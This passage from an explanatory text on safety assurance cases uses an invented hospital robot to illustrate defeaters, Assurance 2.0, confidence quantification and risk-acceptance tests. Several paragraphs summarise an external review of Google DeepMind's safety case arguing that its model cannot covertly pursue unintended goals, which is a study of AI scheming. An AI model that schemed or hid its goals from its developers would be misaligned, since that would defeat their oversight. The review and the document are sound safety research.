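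A robot with an accident bound of 1 and an attack risk of 18 would have the same total of 19, but it would need better network security, while this robot mainly needs more missions. Its accident bound is 18 times the target of 1 per 100,000. To reach that target by the same calculation, the first hospital would have to supply about 1.1 million clean missions. The second hospital would need only 300,000 of its own, because missions in its own corridors need no shift factor, but it would have to find a safe place to start running them.

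## Assurance cases and the doubts they leave open

The second hospital's statement gives a bound and lists its assumptions but offers no reasons to believe them. A manager might ask how the hospital knows that staff at the first hospital reported every injury, or why one survey of the corridors is enough. The hospital can set out its reasons in an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. An assurance case also helps other people find the weak points.

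### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the top claim is the one the whole case supports. Evidence is factual material such as a mission log. An argument step explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. An assumption is a claim the writers accept without further support. The context specifies what the terms in a claim cover.

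For the second hospital, the top claim might be that the robots' residual risk is no higher than the level given in the hospital's statement. The context is the software version, area of use and expiry date, also given there. One branch of the case covers accidental collisions and the other covers security compromise. All the details in the table are invented.

| | Collisions | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
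| Claim | With 95% confidence, accidents cause at most 18 harmful collisions per 100,000 missions | Attacks add at most 1 per 100,000 on average |
| Evidence | 60,000 missions at the first hospital without a harmful collision, and a survey of the second hospital's corridors | A drill in which staff had to stop all 50 robots after a staged takeover |
| Argument step | Multiply the first hospital's bound by the shift factor | Multiply the yearly chance of a takeover by the harm it would cause |
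| Assumption | Staff reported every harmful collision | The chance of a takeover is at most 10% a year |

The case also needs a claim that the two branches cover every harmful collision. Without it, the top claim could be false even if both branches were true.

Engineers usually draw a case as a tree, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for argument strategies and circles for evidence. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) typically uses ovals for claims and rounded rectangles for argument steps. It also has side claims, which justify a step, such as the claim that the two branches are enough.

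*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) restricts Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) to five kinds of step. Writers can split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent one, make a vague term precise, calculate a value or bring in evidence. The paper stresses that a case is far more than its diagram, because the written reasoning behind each step has to convince the reader.

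### Three kinds of doubt

A defeater is a specific reason why some part of a case might be wrong. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, a patient at the first hospital might have broken a wrist in a collision. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Half the mission log, for instance, might come from version 4.1 of the software. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but questions whether it supports the conclusion. Even if the log is accurate and complete, the first hospital might have asked visitors to stay out of the corridors while the robots were running.

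The hospital's response should depend on the kind of doubt. Checking the log again would settle the question about version 4.1 but not the one about visitors. A defeater is a doubt stated as a counter-claim, whereas an assurance deficit is the gap in knowledge that may be the reason for the doubt.

### Removing doubts one at a time

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues used this idea to build a method for assurance cases, now usually called eliminative argumentation. In this method, confidence in a claim grows only as people identify and remove reasons to doubt it. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a successful test adds confidence only once someone says which doubt it removes.

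Their example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs showed no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues then list six reasons why this might not be enough:

- The experts reviewed an old design.
- The review process was poor.
- The logs were inaccurate.
- There were too few trials.
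- The users were not typical.
- The conditions of use were not typical.

In the example, evidence and argument eliminate the first four doubts, and the last two remain. Confidence is written 4|6 and read as "four out of six". This notation isn't a fraction and doesn't mean the claim has a 67% chance of being true.

The researchers rightly care more about the two remaining doubts than about the score. The score gives every doubt the same weight, and anyone can change it by splitting one doubt into three. Suppose the hospital lists six doubts about its accident bound and eliminates all but one, that staff failed to report an injury. Its score would be five out of six, but a single unreported injury would raise the bound from 18 to 28 harmful collisions per 100,000 missions, an increase equal to ten times the target.

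People can always think of another doubt, so Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim seems obvious enough that no further doubt is credible. Deciding when to stop is still a matter of judgement, but the written list of doubts lets a reviewer see where the writers stopped and challenge that decision.

### How Assurance 2.0 handles a doubt

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, starts from the reasons to believe a claim and tests those reasons with doubts, called defeaters. Its standard is indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how defeaters work in the method.

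Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the case. The claim it affects becomes "unsupported" even before the doubt is investigated, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. If the doubt is right, the writers have to change the case and perhaps the system. If it is wrong, they record why and can keep the record for later readers with the same doubt.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Suppose a second survey finds that one situation is five times as common at the second hospital, instead of three times. The calculation behind the bound of 18 then fails, so the method marks the bound as unsupported. But the true accident rate may still be below 18. Calling the bound false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". Evidence can show that a claim is false by contradicting it directly, for example when a test reveals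 a failure. In 2024 the software for Assurance 2.0 did not yet support this kind of reasoning about false claims.

GSN also has an extension for challenges, but it has no "unsupported" status, and experts must decide how far a challenge spreads. Engineers who prefer eliminative argumentation can also use it within Assurance 2.0. They add the opposite of a claim, such as "the robot is unsafe", and try to refute every reason it might be true. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of successful use on real systems, and their references include a case for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

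Assurance 2.0 also asks whether evidence can tell a claim apart from its alternatives. One measure for this comes from I. J. Good, who helped develop the Good–Turing estimate:

log (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Writers don't have to calculate it, but the robot's figures show why it helps. A robot that averages 1 harmful collision per 100,000 missions is 11 times as likely to complete 60,000 missions without one as a robot that averages 5, but only 1.8 times as likely as a robot that averages 2. This record is therefore good evidence against a rate of 5, but only weak evidence that the robot meets the target rather than missing it by a factor of two.

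Doubts about a learned component are especially hard to remove, so Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to base the argument on simpler, conventionally engineered parts that guard the component. They acknowledge that this is difficult when a guard must recognise its surroundings, because recognition usually needs machine learning too.

### When a doubt may stay

Both methods allow for doubts that nobody can remove. Goodenough and colleagues call what is left "residual doubt" and ask whether it is important enough to deserve more work. In Assurance 2.0, the writers may accept a defeater if they explain in writing why the risk it poses is tolerable, given its likelihood and impact. Assurance 2.0 calls an accepted defeater a "residual risk", but "residual doubt" is clearer here because the defeater is a weakness in the argument, not a harm the robot may cause.

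The hospital should probably not accept the doubt about unreported injuries yet, because its impact is large and checking the first hospital's emergency department records might remove it.

But no check will establish the chance of a takeover. The hospital could accept that doubt if it had good evidence that a mechanical speed limiter would keep the harm tolerable even if a takeover happened every year.

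The logical check in Assurance 2.0 treats a doubt as false whether the writers of the case have refuted it or only accepted it. A case can therefore pass the check with several serious doubts that were accepted but never refuted. Whoever approves the robot should read the accepted doubts as well as the top claim.

### Checklists for finding doubts

The hospital can only remove or accept the doubts it has thought of. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to make the search for doubts more systematic. They looked for safety arguments in papers published from 2004 to 2024 and found that many contained parts of a case but no defeaters. Including their own work on small drones, they ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently labelled each defeater, and the group merged overlapping labels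 into seven categories.

| Category | Types listed | Invented example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | 18 | Nobody has proved the robot dangerous, so it is safe |
| Context of use | 5 | A porter leaves a linen cart across the robot's route |
| Validity of evidence | 4 | The survey took place when the orthopaedic ward was half empty |
| Requirements | 5 | Nobody specified what the robot should do if a patient grabs it |
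| Structure | 2 | The only radio link for stopping the robots fails |
| Adversaries | 1 | Someone jams that radio link |
| Uncertainty | 3 | The camera misreads something that nobody foresaw |

The numbers reflect how finely the researchers divided each category, not how often such defeaters occur. The taxonomy takes its 18 fallacies from an earlier one but puts everything an attacker might do under a single type, "malicious intent", so the hospital would need a separate security checklist for its compromise branch. Gohar and colleagues suggest adding specialised lists of attacks where relevant. They also warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new defeaters, and they leave testing the taxonomy with users to future work.

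Using the taxonomy as a checklist still takes judgement. For example, one of its fallacies is calling a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well. That conclusion is too strong, but the flights are still evidence. By the rule of three, they support a failure rate of no more than about 3%.

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, and discussed defeaters in two workshops with defence staff and outside experts. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors based on machine learning, and changes to a system over time. Each template lists possible defeaters, with suggested remedies for most of them.

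For trials and simulations, the defeaters include faulty test equipment, a flawed test process, too little data, poor fidelity and a failure to test critical situations. The templates suggest addressing poor fidelity by using several simulations with different levels of detail and running focused trials on whatever is hardest to simulate. To cover critical situations, they suggest recreating faults from known incidents and sampling more of the rare cases.

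These remedies reduce the doubts about simulation but do not remove them. Several simulators may give the same result because they all omit the same thing, and recreating known incidents covers only failures that have already happened.

Some defeaters in the templates have no ready remedy. Engineers lack validated models for working out a sensor's reliability from test results, and the usual measures of machine learning performance are hard to compare and combine. The response proposed in the templates is further research, so a hospital that needs a decision this year would have to list these problems as residual doubts.

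### Confirmation bias and independent review

The people who write an assurance case usually work for the organisation that wants the system approved. They may look harder for evidence that supports the top claim than for evidence against it, and a well-organised argument can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Gohar and colleagues say that flaws in assurance cases can cause unwarranted confidence and have contributed to several aviation incidents, citing the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan.

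One response is to have the writers argue that the system is unsafe. The software company BlackBerry QNX asks its engineers to do this and to record every doubt about the system's safety. According to BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, this puts confirmation bias to good use, because engineers who set out to find problems tend to find them. The paper is a company's account of its own practice, so it is weak evidence that the method finds more problems than others would. The engineers also work for the company, which may affect which doubts they consider settled.

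Another response is to have outsiders examine the case. Experts disagree about whether these assessors should see the writers' old defeaters. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Other assessors want to know which objections the writers considered and how they answered them. The software for Assurance 2.0 can show or hide the defeaters, so assessors could form their own view first and then compare it with the writers' list.

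*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) describes an outside review of a safety case published by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the case, Google DeepMind argued that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six people spent a total of about four person-months on the review.

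Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and said that they were important but that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable. It had not estimated those risks, explained why they were acceptable, or analyzed how critical its claims were and how much confidence they needed. The reviewers didn't assess confidence themselves, because they thought the argument first had to be sound and its defeaters addressed.

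Nobody can judge the confidence deficit without a statement of both the confidence required and the confidence achieved. Omitting this would be a serious flaw in a case used to approve a system, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used this case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They also had little contact with the company. The review team included Robin Bloomfield and used Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method.

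Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers consider assessing the remaining risk themselves before reading the developer's assessment. The second hospital could likewise ask its reviewers to list their own doubts before reading the hospital's list. Suppose the hospital has listed ten doubts and the reviewers list eight, only two of which are on the hospital's list (invented figures). The six new doubts need answers, and the small overlap suggests that both groups have missed many more.

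## Putting numbers on confidence in an argument

An argument can be much weaker than any of its premises. Suppose the second hospital's case needs ten premises to be true, and the reviewers are 95% confident in each (invented figures). If the premises are independent, the reviewers' confidence that all ten are true can be only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. They would need about 99.5% confidence in each premise to reach 95% for the whole argument.

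Dependence between the premises can move the 60% in either direction. If the only possible fault, such as a falsified mission log, would make all ten premises false together, confidence in the argument is 95%. If no two premises can be false at once, the ten doubts of 5% add up and leave only 50%. Reviewers who know nothing about the dependence can say only that confidence is between 50% and 95%, limits known as Fréchet bounds.

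### Four methods on one small argument

Researchers have proposed several ways to carry confidence from the evidence up to the top claim. An invented argument shows how they differ. The claim is that the robot will stop for the next patient who steps in front of it. For that to happen, the camera must detect the patient and the brakes must stop the robot in time. In staged tests, the camera detected 17 of 18 people, and the brakes worked all 18 times. Adding one success and one failure to each record, to allow for the small number of tests, gives 90% for the camera and 95% for the brakes. If the two are independent, the probability that the robot will stop is 85.5%. However the two depend on each other, the probability is between 85% and 90%.

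A Bayesian network models the dependence using a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. Suppose one encounter in ten happens on a wet floor, where glare confuses the camera and the wheels slip. The engineers think the camera detects the patient 95% of the time on a dry floor and 45% on a wet one, and that the brakes work 100% of the time on a dry floor and 50% on a wet one. The averages are still 90% and 95%, but the estimated chance that the robot stops is now about 88%, because the two failures tend to happen together. If a porter reports that the floor is wet, the estimate drops to 22.5%.

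Dempster–Shafer theory lets an engineer leave part of a judgement open. For the camera, the engineer might assign 0.85 to "detects the patient", 0.05 to "misses the patient" and 0.10 to "could be either". The belief in detection is 0.85, and its plausibility, which is everything not assigned against it, is 0.95. If the engineer also assigns 0.90 to the brakes working, nothing to their failing and leaves 0.10 open, the belief that the robot will stop is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, and the plausibility is 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95. The gap is wide because there were few tests.

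The theory also includes Dempster's rule for combining two opinions on the same question. The rule discards every combination in which the sources contradict each other and scales up the rest, which can produce strange results. For example, two engineers might investigate a near miss. One is 99% sure the camera was at fault, the other is 99% sure it was the software, and each gives the brakes 1%. The brakes are the only cause they both consider possible, so combining their opinions gives 100% certainty that the brakes were at fault. Researchers have since proposed many alternative rules.

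Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, builds on the same idea and adds a way to obtain the numbers from counts. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three add up to 1, and the base rate is the probability someone would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the usual formulas for r supporting and s opposing observations:

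b = r / (r + s + W)
d = s / (r + s + W)
u = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2, and a larger value makes uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence accumulates. The camera's 17 successes and 1 failure give b = 0.85, d = 0.05 and u = 0.10. For the brakes, b = 0.90, d = 0 and u = 0.10. The expected probability is b + a × u, which again gives 90% for the camera and 95% for the brakes.

For a claim that needs two independent premises, the rule is:

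b = b₁b₂ + ((1 − a₁)a₂b₁u₂ + a₁(1 − a₂)u₁b₂) / (1 − a₁a₂)
d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂
u = 1 − b − d

With both base rates at 0.5, belief that the robot will stop is 0.765 + 0.058, or 0.823. Disbelief is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.127. The new base rate is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the expected probability is 0.823 + 0.25 × 0.127, which is 85.5% again. Subjective logic gives the same result as ordinary probability here, but it also shows how much of that result comes from tests and how much from the base rate.

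Baconian counting, the method behind the keypad's "four out of six" score, counts how many of the listed doubts have been eliminated and doesn't use probabilities. The hospital might list four doubts about its tests: the testers used old software, the robot carried no load, the floors were dry, and the people walked more slowly than visitors do. If the hospital has eliminated the doubts about software and load, the score is 2|4.

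| Method | Result for "the robot will stop" (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Probability, premises independent | 85.5% |
| Probability, dependence unknown | 85% to 90% |
| Bayesian network with wet floors | 88% |
| Dempster–Shafer | belief 0.765, plausibility 0.95 |
| Subjective logic | belief 0.82, disbelief 0.05, uncertainty 0.13 |
| Baconian counting | 2 of 4 doubts eliminated |

Of the four methods, only Baconian counting requires the hospital to record that the test floors were dry. The Bayesian network includes wet floors because the engineers happened to think of them. The other two methods would produce the same result whether or not anyone had thought of wet floors.

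### How the premises combine

The rule for combining confidence in the premises can matter more than the confidence in any single premise. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) start with three premises at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence and get between 55% and 99.7% for the conclusion, depending on the rule.

| Relationship between the premises | Calculation | Confidence |
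|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | product | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally weighted part of the problem | average | 85% |
| They address the same doubts, so the weaker ones add nothing | highest value | 90% |
| They address the same problem in different ways, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

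The last row depends heavily on independence. In another of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, for a combined confidence of 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the two methods are different enough, the result falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend averaging for arguments that go through hazards one by one, but it also needs care. For the ten premises at the start, averaging gives 95% instead of 60%. Both answers can be right, but for different claims. If the next dangerous situation will involve exactly one of ten hazards, and the robot has a 95% chance of handling each, it has a 95% chance of handling that situation. The chance that it can handle all ten is still 60% if the hazards are independent. A hospital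 that writes "the robot handles every identified hazard" at the top of its case and then averages has calculated its confidence in the weaker claim that the robot will handle the next dangerous situation.

### Confidence that survives bad evidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined 12 techniques from 15 papers for evidence that the techniques work. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their technique with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

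They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example they couldn't vary fairly.

In six techniques for quantifying confidence in an argument, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. One of these techniques rates how sufficient the evidence for a claim is, from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway expanded that technique's original example from two hazards to 21.

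| Version of the argument | Sufficiency of the safety claim |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
| Evidence for one hazard points strongly the other way | 0.765 |
| All hazards as in the first row, but the operating record contradicts the safety claim | 0.777 |
| As in the second row, but with 19 of the well-supported hazards merged into one | 0.079 |

Only the last of the four versions fails the technique's own standard, yet it describes the same system as the second, with the same evidence. An engineer could make a failing case pass by splitting a hazard into 19 smaller ones.

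Another technique, based on a Bayesian network, includes a rating of how complete the list of hazards is. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A third technique uses a questionnaire to assess whether people can trust a hazard log. The questions include whether someone independent checked the log and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers who checked each other's work could earn the highest score even if that information showed a long history of incompetence.

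Only two techniques were tested empirically. In the first test, 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed from the technique's by roughly one point, about as much as a student's own ratings differed when rating the same argument twice. However, the researchers had used the same experiment to tune the technique, and apparently didn't test it on new data. In the second, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about the technique, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. This shows that the technique sounded convincing to most of them, which is much weaker evidence than a test of its accuracy.

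Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They didn't claim that the mathematics was wrong. They also worried that people might trust a numerical assessment more than an equally uncertain one in words.

### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby answer these counterexamples by calculating confidence only after a case passes review. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers examine the defeaters and check that every claim follows from its support. Strong evidence against one of 21 hazards would stop the case before anyone calculated an average. For the incomplete hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence that the list is complete, so confidence in safety would fall from about 90% to less than 0.1%. A revised version, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance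 2.0 Arguments* (2026), repeats the claim that their method avoids the counterexamples.

The reply is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgment. If they wrongly accepted a weak premise, the average at the top of the argument would still hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby say the numbers can expose premises that are true but less certain than the rest, but someone has to look at each premise's own figure to find them.

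Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on splitting hazards. Two premises at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because evidence divided into ten parts would give less confidence in each part. That holds for one set of tests cut into ten, but not for a hazard that engineers have described in more detail. Their weighted formula is a better defence, though the assessor has to justify the weights. If the stronger premise accounts for half the risk, its ten parts must share that half, and the result stays at 72.5% however many parts there are.

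The reply also doesn't provide the validation that was called for, because it consists of reasoning and examples. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network to study software testing and say that they "plucked" the probabilities "from the air". They argue that the relationships matter more than the values. That is fair if the goal is to understand an argument, but not if someone intends to quote the result.

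### Confidence at every step

Earlier work applied subjective logic to parts of an argument. Herd and colleagues propose rules for applying it to a whole argument tree. Every claim, item of evidence and assumption gets an opinion. Every link gets two, one for how far the conclusion holds if the premise is true and one for how far it holds if the premise is false. This makes the strength of each inference explicit, so someone can challenge it separately from the evidence.

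In one example, three items of evidence support a safety claim through a few layers of smaller claims. Each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. With complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the safety claim is 0.86 and uncertainty is 0.14, because every layer adds some uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, belief falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

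One of the lower claims in the example has no evidence. It doesn't affect the result, because the rule for combining independent support ignores an opinion that is entirely uncertain. This is reasonable when the claim is only a backup for another one, but a reader who saw only the 0.86 wouldn't know that the backup had no evidence.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their rules assume independence and that people often violate this assumption, for instance by calculating several measures of a network's performance from the same dataset. Larger arguments also need a source for more opinions about links. The paper demonstrates the rules on one small example and doesn't test whether the resulting confidence is right.

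### Updating confidence while the system runs

A confidence value calculated before release soon goes out of date. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) attaches safety performance indicators to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts against the claim.

They demonstrate the method in a driving simulator, on a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset. During the simulation, the monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten frames without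 a violation raise belief slightly. A violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief, and belief recovers slowly afterwards.

Ordinary Bayesian updating wouldn't apply that extra penalty. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues added it because they want a quick response to signs of danger. The result works better as an alarm than as a probability. A fleet operator could, for example, add human supervision whenever disbelief passed a set level.

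The starting opinion also treats the network's detection rate as if it were the degree of belief in the safety claim. The counts estimate how often the network detects a cone, but the claim is that its performance is good enough. If the 2,440 cones were independent, the counts would make it almost certain that the network detects between 90% and 99% of cones. Belief in the claim should then be near 1 if the required rate is 90% and near 0 if it is 99%, but the formula leaves out the required rate.

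The method needs more work before a hospital could use it. The simulator records the position of every cone, so missed cones can be counted, but a robot in a hospital corridor has no such record of the patients around it. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although a cone hidden behind another may stay hidden for several seconds. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

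### The work involved

Graydon and Holloway had also complained that nobody had shown the techniques to be practical for a full-sized case. One technique needed nine probabilities for every step of the argument, and another needed at least 51 diagram elements for every item of evidence. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (June 2026), Diemert and Weber estimated the effort for three methods: one based on Bayesian networks, one based on Dempster–Shafer theory, and their own, Certus, which replaces probabilities with nine levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain".

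The estimates use a regular tree similar in size to six published cases, which average 370 elements each. The typical estimate assumes that software fills in sensible defaults and that one step in five needs individual attention.

| Method, for a case of about 350 elements | Decisions, typical | Decisions, worst case | Hours, typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |
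| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |

In the worst case, a Certus user has to write a rule for every combination of belief levels, which means 81 rules for a claim with two premises and 729 for one with three. The paper estimates that this would take 270 hours, but its stated assumptions give only about 94, so one of its numbers is probably wrong.

The estimated hours are rough because Diemert and Weber relied on intuition when they allowed five minutes to judge each item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how beliefs combine. Nobody used the methods on a real case for this study. Five minutes might be enough to confirm that someone signed a report, but not to work out whether staff at the first hospital reported every injury. Diemert also works for a company that sells software for assurance cases.

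The effort these methods require affects whether people use them at all. In a 2025 survey of how practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases, Diemert, Weber and a colleague reported that a key barrier was the extra work of assessing confidence on top of preparing the case. Herd and colleagues also point to poor guidance on how to produce the numbers and what they mean. A method that took 13 hours could take little time compared with the rest of a safety case, but people still need a reason to believe its answer.

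### Ranking weak points, and the missing calibration

The numbers are most useful for comparing parts of the same argument. In the small example, halving the doubt about the camera would raise confidence that the robot will stop from 85.5% to about 90%, while halving the doubt about the brakes would raise it only to about 88%. If the two improvements cost the same, the hospital should improve the camera first. This holds even if both starting figures are somewhat wrong, as long as the camera is the more doubtful of the two.

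A calculation can also reveal a weak point. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software example, faulty software passed its tests 33% of the time, largely because the procedure for judging the test results was unreliable. Requiring a specification that was easier to test against reduced this to 13%. These probabilities are invented, but anyone can change them and see whether the same weak point appears.

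An estimate of risk can also take into account confidence in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby weight the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong by the probability of each, then add the two. Suppose the second hospital expects 18 harmful collisions per 100,000 missions if its argument is right, fears 200 if it is wrong, and is 90% confident in the argument (the 200 and the 90% are invented). Its overall estimate is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 200, or about 36 per 100,000 missions. More than half of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so another month spent checking the argument may be more useful than a tighter bound on collisions.

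This last use requires the 90% to be a real probability, and nobody has shown that it is. Confidence figures are calibrated if about nine in ten claims given 90% confidence turn out to be true. Graydon and Holloway also proposed easier tests. A method should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and also across different acceptable arguments for the same system. They also wanted researchers to compare assessed confidence with accident records to see whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents, though they recognised that accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential. None of the 2025 and 2026 papers on calculating confidence makes that comparison.

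Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of accepted claims are false would take a long time. Researchers would need about 60 assurance cases whose top claims all proved true. If each claimed a rate of at most 1 harmful collision per 100,000 missions, checking one of them would take about 300,000 missions without such a collision.

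## Deciding to release a system, and checking the decision afterwards

The second hospital has to decide whether to use its robots long before anyone could check 60 assurance cases against accident records. It needs an acceptance criterion, which could be a target of 1 harmful collision per 100,000 missions. Engineers and regulators use four main tests of acceptable risk, and the same robot can pass one and fail another.

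### Four tests of acceptable risk

The car industry's usual test for releasing a system is the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances. The test sets no numerical limit, so each developer has to work out what would satisfy it.

A positive risk balance means that the new system causes less harm overall than whatever it replaces, which for self-driving cars is usually human drivers. A German government ethics commission adopted this test for automated driving in 2017.

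French railway engineers developed a similar comparison, in which a new system must be at least as safe as comparable systems already in service. British practice requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so an operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose the hospital knows every rate exactly (all figures here are invented). Porters pushing trolleys injure someone 4 times per 100,000 trips. In the same corridors, the rate is 1.5 for an older delivery robot and 2 for the new one. A cheap contact bumper would cut the new robot's rate to 1.

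| Test | New robot without the bumper | New robot with the bumper |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance, against porters | passes | passes |
| At least as good as the older robot | fails | passes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | fails, because the bumper is cheap | passes, if no other measure is worth its cost |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | fails, if the hospital uses its target of 1 | depends on who gets hurt |

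Suppose that, with the bumper, the robot causes 0.8 injuries per 100,000 missions to patients on crutches and 0.2 to everyone else. If porters caused only 0.2 injuries per 100,000 missions to patients on crutches, replacing them with the robot would cut total injuries by three quarters but quadruple injuries to patients on crutches.

In practice the hospital doesn't know the robot's rate. Its evidence supports a bound of 18 per 100,000, so it couldn't show that the robot is safer than even the porters. A robot can meet all four tests without anyone being able to show that it does.

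### Koopman's objection to averages

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. Like the experts at the 2024 seminar, he worries that an average can hide a shift of risk onto one group, such as pedestrians. It can also hide driving that a court would call negligent in a person. Years of careful driving don't excuse a motorist who runs a red light and kills someone, and Koopman sees no reason to treat a company's software differently.

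The main reply is that delaying release also causes deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That model compares total harm under different release dates, so it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unfixed once the cars are on the road.

The two views do conflict when a fault would take years to fix. If nobody could improve the robot's detection of crutches before 2029, someone who wanted the fewest total injuries would use it everywhere now. Someone who accepted Koopman's objection would keep it away from patients on crutches until then, even if porters injured more people in the meantime.

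### How Waymo decides

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo lists the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a new version of its driving system may operate without a driver.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | How it judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, weak performance and foreseeable misuse | Risk targets, and completion of the analyses |
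| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do | Risk assessment, for example with a matrix |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each safety requirement | Pass or fail, with a risk review of the failures |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start | Scores against a reference model of driver behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Comparison with human drivers |
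| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Passing scores and target rates, plus a review of selected events |
| Vulnerable road users | Events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Qualitative analysis against targets |
| High severity | Scenarios that could seriously injure someone, and how often new ones turn up | Coverage, predicted outcomes and a qualitative view of what remains unknown |
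| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm | Resolution of every bug in scope |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Risk matrix, with review of anything above "very low" |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service | Continuous monitoring, with power to suspend the service |

The criteria for collision avoidance testing, predicted collision risk, impeded progress and rules of the road mainly compare driving with numerical targets. Predicted collision risk is the closest to the hospital's injury bound. It combines actual collisions with simulated versions of near misses, so it depends partly on the simulation gap. The high-severity criterion uses new discoveries much as Good–Turing estimation does.

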